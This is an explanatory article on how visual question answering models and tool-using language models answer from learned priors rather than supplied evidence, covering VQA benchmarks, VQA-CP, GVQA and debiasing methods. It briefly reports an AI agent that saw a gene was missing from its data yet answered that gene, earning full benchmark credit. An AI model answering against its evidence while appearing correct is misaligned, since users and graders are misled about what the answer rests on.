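# Models that answer from priors instead of supplied evidence: what visual question answering research shows

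## Answering from a prior and answering from evidence

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A system that saw mostly white plates in training may well answer "white" when asked the color of a black plate in a photograph. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) argued in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that the models of the time behaved this way, relying more on correlations learned from pairs of questions and answers, such as white being a plausible color for a plate, than on the image.

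The same mistake can occur without any image. Suppose a user asks a language model assistant for the population of a town. The assistant queries a database, which returns 61,400, a figure that includes the residents of a recently absorbed neighboring town. The web pages in the model's training data predate the merger and give 48,000, and the assistant reports that number instead. This example is invented, but *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) mentions user reports of models that reject the actual date, a calculation or a recent event even when a tool has supplied it correctly.

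*Supplied evidence* is the image, document, tool result or observation that the model has to answer from. A *tool result* is the text or data that a program returns when a model calls it. A *prior* is what the model would answer, and with what probability, before taking the supplied evidence into account. In VQA the prior comes from the wording of the question, and researchers write it as P(a|q), the probability of answer a given only the question q. In the case of the town, the prior comes from *parametric memory*, what a language model learned in training and can state without any document. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) defines a *tool-memory conflict*, a clash between parametric memory and a tool, as f(q) ≠ f(q; T), where f(q) is the model's answer from memory and f(q; T) is its answer with the set of tools T.

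*Evidence neglect* is answering as if the supplied evidence were absent or different, without good reason to distrust it. The last condition matters because a model is sometimes right to set evidence aside.

### The VQA task and its scoring

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, built the dataset on which much of the later work rests. They took 204,721 photographs and had crowd workers write three questions about each, asking for questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that required the image. Ten other workers then answered each question, usually in one word. A model's answer scores

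accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

If seven of the ten people call the plate "black", two "dark gray" and one "gray", then "black" scores 1, "dark gray" scores 2/3 and "white" scores 0. (Strictly, the evaluators average the formula over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which lowers "dark gray" to 0.60.) A synonym scores 0 unless at least one of the ten people used it.

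By this measure, people scored 83.30% when they saw the image. When they saw only the question, common sense still got them 40.81% overall and 67.60% on yes-or-no questions.

### Why a correct answer does not prove that the model used the evidence

The formula compares only words, so a model that answers "white" about every plate gets full marks on every white plate. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found an extreme case in the same dataset, where always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87% without reading the rest of the question.

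A model could even be more accurate on questions where it often gave the same answer. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 different images. A standard model at the time gave the same answer to at least half the images for 56% of these questions, and the winner of that year's VQA competition did so for 40%. On questions where the winner gave the same answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 60% on the whole validation set.

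Those were small systems, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from a dataset. They then asked an AI agent which gene identifies those cells in the dataset. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but answered PECAM1 anyway, as the only option left, and the benchmark gave it full credit.

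Zhang and Li argue that reading an agent's work more closely cannot settle whether it answered from the evidence or from a prior. For any run on the original data, two agents could produce exactly the same steps and final answer, yet differ when the data is altered, with one moving to the newly supported answer and the other repeating the old one. A grader who sees only the original run must therefore give both agents the same mark.

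### Testing by intervention

Changing the evidence can tell the two agents apart. A model uses its evidence if its answer changes when the evidence changes in a relevant way and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. A *withheld-evidence test* removes the evidence and checks whether the model still answers and how often it is right. A *swapped-evidence test* replaces the evidence with a version that supports a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes.

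Goyal and colleagues ran an early test of whether models change their answers when the image changes, using the VQA dataset. For most questions in the dataset, they found a second photograph that was similar to the original but had a different correct answer. A model that had led the public leaderboard in June 2016 gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%.

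Zhang and Li applied both tests, with a control, to 18 questions about single-cell data. For the control, they shuffled and renamed entries without changing anything relevant. For the tests, they removed the evidence for the correct answer or altered the data to support another option. They confirmed what each edited file supported using a statistic chosen in advance. Agents running on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Irrelevant edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the question did. When the evidence pointed to another option, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also followed the altered data and, when the evidence was removed, changed its answer or said that the data could not decide. Accuracy by that standard was 41%.

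This was probably not mainly a failure of analysis. On ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with an opaque identifier, which left the evidence intact but gave the agents little to recall. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, accuracy with data barely changed, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could read the data, but when they saw familiar gene names, they often answered from what they already knew.

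The correct response depends on the kind of change. For questions about documents, Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, expects a model to:

- answer and cite the source when the support is there;
- do the same when irrelevant passages surround it;
- decline to answer when the support is gone;
- flag the conflict when another passage contradicts it.

With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 91% of the answerable cases correctly and handled all four versions properly for 85% of 40 questions. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 74% and 50%, so its accuracy on answerable cases doesn't reflect many of its failures.

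The results of interventions that withdraw evidence can be hard to interpret. A multiple-choice question may remain answerable because the evidence against the other options is still there, and about one in five of the correct runs in Zhang and Li's study fitted this pattern. Evidence can also be redundant. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data systems to their root cause, includes a test that blocks a crucial record when an agent first opens it. Blocking the record changed the submitted diagnosis in only a modest share of cases. The agents may not have depended on the record, or they may have found the same information elsewhere, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations. The fact that an agent opened the right file is also only weak evidence that it used the file.

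### Neglect and justified distrust

Suppose that the evidence changes and the answer does not. The model may have neglected the evidence, or it may have had good grounds to think the evidence wrong. Bayes' rule gives the standard for telling these apart. In odds form, for two possible answers A and B and a tool that returns B, it reads

P(B | tool returns B) / P(A | tool returns B) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(tool returns B | B is true) / P(tool returns B | A is true)].

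The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the tool result favors B.

Suppose the prior favors A over B by 95 to 5, and the tool returns B. If the tool is right 98% of the time, the odds of B to A become 5/95 × 98/2, or about 2.6 to 1, giving B a probability of about 72%. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, the odds become 5/95 × 80/20, or about 0.21 to 1, giving B a probability of about 17%. A model that answers A therefore neglects the evidence if it has the better tool, but is justified if it has the worse one. With this prior, A and B are equally likely when the tool is right 95% of the time.

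*Justified distrust* is therefore keeping the prior answer because it is still more probable after accounting for the source's reliability. This justification applies less often than it seems to. The calculation above assumes that a mistaken tool can only return B, but a database can return many different wrong answers. If the 80% tool were equally likely to return any of ten wrong figures when it erred, B being one of them when A is true, it would be much less likely to return B by mistake, and the probability of B would rise from 17% to about 68%. Doubt is also a reason to check again. In the two-answer case, if a second independent tool with 80% reliability also returned B, the probability of B would rise to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%.

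The prior deserves the same scrutiny as the tool. A person who has seen one head in two coin tosses and a person who has seen twenty in forty both put the chance of heads at one half. If each started with no view about the coin, one more head moves the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to about 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine open-weight models 64 tosses, either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts, and then showed them new tosses. For an ideal observer, either form would have a weight of 64. For the models, the record had a weight of 20 to 53 and the summary 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a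 reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 for either form.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models with a Bayesian reference given the same evidence in two test environments. After only a few experiments, the models' probabilities had moved far from the reference's, although native reasoning modes narrowed the gap considerably in one environment. So a model that keeps its prior answer has not necessarily weighed the evidence and found it too weak to change that answer.

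An unchanged answer alone doesn't show whether a model neglected the evidence or had good reason to doubt it. One way to help tell them apart is to vary the stated reliability of the source, since a model with good reason for doubt should follow the evidence more often as the source improves. It also helps to check whether the model mentions the conflict. Zhang and Li grant that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When the reversal looked biologically ordinary, 67% of runs followed it, only slightly more than for other reversals. This pattern looks much more like neglect than considered doubt.

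The opposite error is believing evidence that is wrong. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) measured both errors by recording what models answered from memory and then giving them tool results known to be right or wrong. This yields four cases: both sources right, only memory right, only the tool right, and neither right. No fixed preference for one source can succeed in all of them. The four small instruction-tuned models tested mostly deferred to the tool, whether or not it was right. They followed a correct tool over their own mistaken memory in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases, but kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5% to 17.1%.

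*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the name of a real treatment with the word "toaster" in counterfactual medical evidence. After about six mentions, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations grouped "toaster" with real medical interventions. Any method that stops a model from ignoring supplied evidence by making it accept whatever it reads will make this error worse.

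### Why VQA is an instructive case

VQA makes these questions unusually easy to study. The evidence is a photograph, so a researcher can remove or replace it without changing the question. The priors can also be counted, which nobody can do for everything a large language model absorbed in training. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions in the original dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many".

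Researchers have also long tested repairs on shared benchmarks. One of these is VQA-CP, a re-split of the data in which common answers differ between training and test. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate systems that combine images and text, classes VQA-CP with the stress tests designed to expose shortcuts behind high scores. Years of results on the same data can show which repairs held up.

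Extending the plate example to databases is an analogy, and its limits need checking. A clear photograph of a black plate is hardly ever wrong about the plate's color, so the likelihood ratio is enormous, and a model that answers "white" is almost always neglecting the evidence. When the photograph is murky, it is reasonable to use the prior. Agrawal and colleagues suggested in 2017 that future models fall back on general knowledge, such as that the sky is usually blue, when their confidence in the visual answer is low. Databases go out of date and documents contain errors far more often than photographs show a plate in the wrong color, so a model's parametric memory is sometimes the better source.

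How often models follow evidence also depends on its form. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments on documents that contradict what a model learned in training. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time when researchers replaced a correct name in a passage with a wrong one, but changed their answers about 96% of the time when given fluent passages written to support the other answer. The paper attributes the difference to coherence, since the other details in a passage with one swapped name still fit the original answer. A swapped photograph has no such leftover text, so rates of neglect measured in VQA can't be assumed to apply to documents.

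## How VQA models came to answer from the question

The VQA models of the mid-2010s were mostly classifiers. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues published with the dataset in 2015, one network turned the photograph into a list of numbers and a second did the same for the question. Further layers combined the two lists and assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers. Training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer, regardless of whether that probability came from the photograph or the question.

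### What the training loss rewards

The usual objective is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one question equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that 80% of the training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes" and the rest have the answer "no". An untrained model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, whatever the photograph shows, has an average loss of

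−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

The model's best guess is always "yes", which is right 80% of the time. Training only had to link the first words of the question to one number to reach that accuracy.

To reduce the remaining 0.50 nats of loss, the model must distinguish the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, which generally requires the photograph. Gradient descent, the training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For the score behind "yes", the gradient on a single question is p − y, where p is now the probability of "yes", and y is 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 otherwise. Once p reaches 0.8, each "yes" question contributes −0.2 and each "no" question contributes +0.8. The average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the prior stops changing.

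Now add a visual feature v that equals +1 when the object is in the photograph and −1 when it is absent. The gradient on its weight is the average of (p − y) × v. The size of this gradient is 0.50 before the model learns the prior and 0.32 afterwards. The more lopsided the answers, the less gradient is left:

| Share of "yes" in training | Loss from the prior alone (nats) | Gradient left for the visual feature |
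|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Real visual features were far from perfect. If v matched the object's presence only 70% of the time, its gradient at the start of training in the 80% case would be 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the prior. Once the model had learned the prior, v's gradient would fall to 0.13.

This explains why a model learns the prior first, but not why it would keep relying on it. A gradient of 0.32 still changes the weights, and a perfect visual feature could eventually bring the loss close to zero.

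One reason, according to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), is that once a model classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes little gradient towards learning any other. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned a curved boundary between two classes of points on a plane, using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and the usual regularization methods did not restore the curved boundary. The paper's proof covers a simplified case with very wide networks, two classes and two features.

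Biases learned early in training may also persist. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a model trained jointly on several kinds of input goes through a phase of using only one, and the resulting bias remains despite attempts to rebalance the gradients.

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, examined the mistakes that a trained VQA model still made on its own training data. The loss was large when the model gave a rare answer instead of a frequent correct one. It was much smaller when the model gave a frequent answer instead of a rare correct one, such as "2" for a photograph of four objects. These losses come only from errors left at the end of training, so they don't contradict the example above, in which each rare "no" question has a loss of 1.61 nats and each "yes" question only 0.22. A model can answer "2"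 while giving "4" nearly as much probability, and the loss is then small enough that training does little to correct the error. Guo and colleagues also found that the gradients in the part of the network that reads the question kept growing during training, while those in the layer that picks the answer shrank. They attribute the prior to the question-reading part, although the size of a gradient shows only how strongly training is pushing on the weights, not what they encode.

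The same accounting works for the data behind newer models. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define the *visual information gain* of a training answer as

VIG = loss given the question alone − loss given the question and the image,

averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. In the 80% example, a model that read every photograph perfectly would have an average gain of 0.50 nats. Lee and Hwang measured the gain on the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with a blurred image standing in for a missing one. In their examples, the image lowered the loss by 6.08 nats for "black" and 3.59 for "white", but by only 0.01 for "of" and 0.03 for "the". Nobody needs a photograph to predict "of". But standard training gives all these tokens equal weight, and the data also contain whole questions that common sense can answer. Lee and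 Hwang suspect that the abundance of such material is a main cause of the bias towards language.

### Why an ordinary test set hid the problem

A conventional test set is a random sample from the same collection as the training set. If 80% of the "Is there a" questions in the training set are answered "yes", about 80% in the test set will be too, and a model that always answers "yes" will score about 80% on these questions.

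Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial task that shows how much such a test can miss. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a reliable feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. They gave the shortcut ten times the scale of the reliable feature so that the model would learn it faster. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified them all correctly. On new examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than chance. The reliable feature alone would have given a perfect score.

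Most of the remaining loss and gradient came from the 10% of training examples where the shortcut failed. The model could have reduced that loss by switching to the reliable feature, but it memorized the noise in those examples instead. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut held and about 30% of the time where it failed. If the shortcut held in 90% of test examples, as it did in training, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. If it held in only 10%, accuracy would be 36%.

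Puli and colleagues prove that linear models behave this way when the shortcut is strong enough and the data have enough noisy dimensions, and they report similar results for neural networks. In VQA, the photograph rarely predicts the answer that cleanly, so models are probably even more likely to rely on the shortcut.

The scores in the original VQA paper fit this account. Agrawal and colleagues trained a *blind baseline*, a model that receives only the question, which scored 50.39%. Adding the photograph raised the score to 57.75%. On yes-or-no questions, the score rose only from 78.41% to 80.50%. Image features raised accuracy on "what color" questions from 33.37% to 43.53% but lowered it on "how many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%.

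The blind model also beat people who had to guess without the photograph, by almost ten points overall and by almost eleven on yes-or-no questions. It had learned regularities peculiar to the dataset, which common sense alone could not supply. Many of them arose because the question writers could see the photographs. They tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one, and Goyal and colleagues report that 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes". The writers also asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered in snow.

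Text datasets had the same weakness. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) classified 67% of one large test set correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that a model given only the hypothesis beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model, now with a pretrained network inside.

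### Three tests of model behavior

A blind baseline shows how accurate guessing can be, but not whether a model that has the photograph is guessing. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on three models in their 2016 study of model behavior. The first was basic and used a single description of the whole photograph. The second used *attention*, a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of the photograph than to others. The third, MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling), also used attention and had won that year's VQA competition. The models' accuracies on the validation set were 54%, 57% and 60%, respectively.

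The researchers also tested whether the models failed on novel cases. For each test question and its photograph, they found the most similar pairs in the training data, judging similarity by the model's internal representation just before it chose an answer. They then correlated accuracy with the average distance to these neighbors. The correlation was −0.41 for the basic model and −0.42 for the attention model, so both tended to do worse on pairs that were less like the training data. For MCB it was −0.14, which was not significant.

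This result could also mean that unusual questions are simply harder. The researchers chose the number of neighbors that gave the strongest correlation, which inflates the figures a little.

A second version of the test gives better evidence of guessing. It measured how far the correct answer was, in meaning, from the answers to the neighboring training questions. The correlations were −0.62 for both the basic model and the attention model, and −0.47 for MCB. In one example, the training data included questions about the color of traffic cones, but those cones were orange. The basic model then failed on a photograph of green cones, even though "cone" and "green" had both appeared in training and the question is easy for anyone who looks at the picture.

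To find out how much of the question the models used, Agrawal and colleagues gave them the opening words and added the rest bit by bit. With half the question, the basic model gave the same answer as with the full question 40% of the time, the attention model 49% and MCB 45%. Their accuracy with half the question was 68%, 74% and 67%, respectively, of their accuracy with the full question. On yes-or-no questions, the attention model did as well with the first few words as with all of them. Some questions contain everything important in their first half, so not every early answer is premature. But the opening words also identify the question type, and with it the prior. When the researchers deleted one class of words at a time, removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the answers most.

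The last test, from the previous section, measured the share of repeated questions for which a model gave the same answer to at least half the photographs. The share was 42% for the attention model, 40% for MCB and 56% for the basic model, so attending to regions of the photograph seems to have helped somewhat. A related check started with one real input and an average of the other, then replaced the average with the real input. Replacing the average question changed the basic and attention models' answers about 40% more than replacing the average photograph did.

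Agrawal and colleagues called this behavior "in some sense 'correct'", because the training objective is to capture the statistics of the dataset, and those statistics favored it. If that's right, better training on the same data would not help much. Researchers had to change the data, the objective or the model's structure.

### VQA v2: two photographs for every question

The first large attempt changed the data. Answers have to vary for the same question, not just be balanced between "yes" and "no" overall. Otherwise a model can still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" and "Is the man standing" with "no", and guessing this way is right 69% of the time.

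*Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes by adding a closely related scene with the opposite answer for nearly every question. Workers could not edit photographs as finely as clipart, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues looked for a suitable second photograph among existing ones. For each question, they used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

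The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes this was because the object in question was too small in the original for the similar photographs to contain it, and sometimes because the photograph they needed hardly exists, such as one of a banana that is not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as for the original photograph. The finished dataset had about 1.1 million pairs of questions and photographs. The entropy of the answers within a question type, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56%.

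Accuracy fell as soon as models trained on the old data met the new photographs:

| Training data | Test data | Blind | Basic | Attention | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21% | 54.40% | 57.09% | 60.36% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.40% | 47.56% | 50.31% | 54.22% |
| Balanced, cut to the original size | Balanced | 41.47% | 49.23% | 51.88% | 56.08% |
| Balanced, all of it | Balanced | 43.01% | 51.62% | 54.57% | 59.14% |

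The fall was steepest on yes-or-no questions, where MCB's accuracy went from 81.20% to 70.40%. Most of the fall could come from guesses based on the question that were no longer right, since the blind model, which sees no photographs, lost 6.8 points and the other models lost between 6.1 and 6.8. Part of it may instead come from the difficulty of telling apart the two photographs in a pair, which look alike.

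Training on balanced data recovered some of the lost accuracy, and using more data recovered more. It also changed the models' behavior modestly. The attention model gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%, even though the two photographs usually called for different answers. It got both right in 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%.

Balancing weakened the priors but did not remove them, and a blind model, which sees only the question, could still score 43.01%. The training and test questions also had a similar mix of answers, so learning the remaining priors could still improve a model's test score.

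### VQA-CP: different priors in training and test

In 2017, Agrawal and colleagues removed that last advantage by dividing the existing data differently. They called the result VQA-CP, for "VQA under Changing Priors", and made one version from the original dataset and another from VQA v2. The procedure was as follows:

1. They merged the training and validation questions. (The answers to the official test questions are not public.)
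2. They grouped the questions by type, meaning the first few words, and by correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group.
3. They went through the groups and put the next one in the test set, unless it was already in the training set.
4. They listed the words in the test groups' question types and answers that did not yet appear in any training group. The unassigned group that covered the most words on this list went to the training set.
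5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 until the test set held about a third of the data, and put all the remaining groups in the training set.

Suppose the group with the question type "what color is the" and the answer "black" goes to the test set. The group with the same type and the answer "white" covers four of its five words, so it is a good candidate for training. "Black" stays uncovered until another training group supplies it, such as "what color are the" with the answer "black". A model can then learn what black looks like from the training set, but it never sees "black" as the answer to a question that begins "What color is the".

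Step 4 matters because it would be unfair to penalize a model for words that were missing from its training data. In v2, 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. Both sets also use the same kind of photographs, but the prior differs. The most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

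Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested six methods on the ordinary division of VQA v2 and then on the new one. Three were the blind model, the basic model and MCB. The fourth was a rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type. The other two were Neural Module Networks (NMN), which assemble a network from small parts according to the structure of the question, and Stacked Attention Networks (SAN), a widely used attention model.

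| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Blind | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| Basic | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

Accuracy in the first row should in principle fall to zero, because no test answer is correct in training for the same question type. It stays above zero because the ten people who answered each question did not always agree, and an answer that only one or two of them gave still earns partial credit.

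SAN scored 9.01 points more than the blind model on both the ordinary division and VQA-CP, so the two models lost the same amount. The match to two decimal places must be luck, but the photographs seem to have added about as much to SAN's score in both settings. Its score fell because guessing from the question earned fewer points on VQA-CP. MCB's lead over the blind model grew from 16.7 points to 20.4, so it was using the photographs to some extent all along. SAN was slightly ahead of NMN on the ordinary division but 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP, so the ordinary test had not reliably shown which model made better use of the photographs.

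MCB's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than random guessing. Its accuracy fell much less, from 51.76% to 40.57%, on questions whose answer was neither "yes", "no" nor a number. In VQA-CP v1, which is built from the original dataset, the usual answer to "Is there a" questions was "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set, and every model's accuracy on these questions dropped by about 70%.

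VQA-CP is a harsh test because it deliberately makes the prior wrong. Some of the points models lose on it come from sensible guesses about unclear photographs that would have been right on ordinary data. The split is also predictable, since an answer that is common for a question type in training is likely to be wrong in the test. This later allowed some methods to score well without making more use of the photograph.

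### GVQA: separating what to look for from what to answer

The paper that introduced VQA-CP also proposed a model, GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), whose structure was meant to make the shortcut hard to learn. Agrawal and colleagues observed that a question indicates both what to look at and what kind of answer is acceptable. For "What color is the plate?", these are the plate and a color. They argued that ordinary models confuse the two, and GVQA handles them in separate components.

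If the question is "What color is the plate?" and the photograph shows a black plate, a simple rule removes "What color is the" and leaves "plate". The *visual concept classifier* uses that word to find the relevant part of the photograph, then scores about 2,000 concepts, including "plate", "round" and "black". The *answer cluster predictor* reads the full question without the photograph and picks one of 50 clusters of similar answers, in this case colors. A final component combines the two results and answers "black", the color that the photograph supports.

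The component that processes the photograph never receives the words "What color is the", and the one that processes those words can select only a kind of answer, so neither can learn by itself that "white" is the usual reply to such questions. The model could still learn some of this prior, because the visual component receives the word "plate" and plates in the training data may mostly be white. The final component also trains on the skewed answers, so it could relearn part of the prior.

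GVQA handles yes-or-no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the visual concept classifier found shorts on the person. The answer depends on this check, so how often "yes" was correct in training should matter less.

Agrawal and colleagues built GVQA on SAN, so SAN is the natural comparison. GVQA had higher overall accuracy on both versions of VQA-CP, with 39.23% against SAN's 26.88% on v1 and 31.30% against 24.96% on v2. To check that the gain did not come from a lucky split, they compared the models on four different splits of the v2 data. GVQA was more accurate on all four, by an average of 7.14 points.

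Nearly all of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. On VQA-CP v2, GVQA raised accuracy on these from 38.35% to 57.99%, but only from 11.14% to 13.68% on questions about numbers and from 21.74% to 22.14% on all other questions. MCB, which had a stronger image network but no special protection against priors, scored 40.57% on these other questions and was still more accurate overall.

The researchers also replaced GVQA's components one at a time with conventional ones, using VQA-CP v1:

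- Without the component that extracts the concept from a yes-or-no question, overall accuracy fell from 39.23% to 27.28%, close to SAN's score.
- When the visual component received the full question, accuracy fell to 33.55%.
- When an ordinary question-reading network took the place of the answer cluster predictor, accuracy was 39.40%, practically unchanged.

Explicitly choosing a plausible kind of answer was half of the idea behind GVQA, but it added nothing measurable to accuracy in the complete system. Agrawal and colleagues defend this step because it lets a developer see, for example, that GVQA predicted that the answer would be a color and detected "green", and so find out which component made a mistake.

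GVQA did worse than SAN when the priors were dependable. It scored 48.24% against SAN's 52.02% on ordinary VQA v2 data, and 51.12% against 55.86% on the original dataset. The two models tended to fail on different questions, so always choosing the better of their two answers would have scored 61.96% on VQA v2, compared with 56.68% for the same choice between two separately trained copies of SAN. But it was hard to know whether to rely on the prior for a given photograph, and simply multiplying the two models' confidences gave only 52.96%, half a point more than combining two copies of SAN.

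## Fixes that use a question-only model

GVQA weakened the shortcut by restricting what each of its components received, so using this fix meant adopting a whole new model. From 2018 onwards, several groups kept existing models and changed how they trained them, mainly by training a question-only model (a blind baseline) alongside the main one. The question-only model's predictions show which answers the main model could reach without the photograph, and the groups used them to keep the main model from learning the same shortcut.

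Most of these papers tested their methods on UpDn (Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention), a model that runs an object detector over the photograph and then gives more weight to the objects that matter for the question. With ordinary training, UpDn scores 39.74% on VQA-CP v2.

### Adversarial regularization

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small question-only network to the question's *encoding*, the list of numbers that represents it in the main model, and trained this network against the part of the model that produces the encoding. If L_VQA is the main model's loss and L_Q is the question-only network's loss, then

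- the question-only network minimizes L_Q;
- the question encoder minimizes L_VQA − λL_Q, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because of the minus sign, training changes the encoder so that the question-only network does worse. For example, if that network can work out "white" from the encoding of "What color is the plate?", training alters the encoding to make this harder.

But the encoder's two training goals conflict. The main model needs an encoding that shows the question is about the color of a plate, and any such encoding also lets a second network learn that plates are usually white. The encoder can prevent this completely only by discarding part of the question's meaning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a large λ removes even the information that "What color" calls for a color. Grand and Belinkov (2019) give an example of this damage in *Adversarial Regularization for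 Visual Question Answering*, where the regularized model answered "beach" to a question about an animal.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second term, the entropy of the question-only network's prediction minus the entropy of the main model's prediction. It rewards the encoder when the question-only network is unsure and the main model, which also has the photograph, is confident. If the question-only network gives "white" a probability of 0.8 and "black" 0.2, and the main model gives "black" 0.95 and "white" 0.05, the difference is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 nats.

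The two terms worked much better together than separately on SAN, the attention model that GVQA was built on. Its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 27.24% with the adversary, to 25.75% with the entropy term and to 33.29% with both. A question-only network given SAN's encoding scored 13.85% on the training data instead of 24.84%, so the answer was harder to predict from the encoding.

UpDn gained only 1.43 points overall. Its accuracy rose from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes-or-no questions but fell from 46.05% to 35.48% on questions whose answer is not "yes", "no" or a number. These other questions have many possible answers, so losing part of the question should reduce accuracy on them the most.

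### A product of two models

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, left the encoding alone and changed the prediction that the loss applies to. They first trained a *bias-only model*, which gives each answer a probability b(a). They then trained the main model, which gives it a probability p(a), on the combined prediction

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a).

This is a *product of experts*. Only the main model learns at this stage, and it answers alone at test time.

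Suppose that 80% of the plates in the training data are white and the rest are black. The bias model gives "white" 0.8 and "black" 0.2, and the untrained main model gives each 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient on the main model's score for "white" now depends on the combined prediction:

- for a white plate, 0.8 − 1 = −0.2;
- for a black plate, 0.8 − 0 = +0.8.

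A black plate therefore produces four times the gradient of a white one. White plates are four times as common, so the gradients cancel out and don't push the main model towards "white". Without the bias model, the average gradient would be 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, and the main model would start to learn the prior.

The product stores the prior in a model that the researchers later discard, but it does not strengthen the signal from the photograph. A perfect visual feature gets an average gradient of 0.32, exactly as it does in ordinary training once the model has learned the prior.

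The combined prediction is best when it equals P(a|q,v), the probability of the answer given the question and the photograph v. If b(a) equals P(a|q), the main model should therefore converge to

p(a) ∝ P(a|q,v) / P(a|q).

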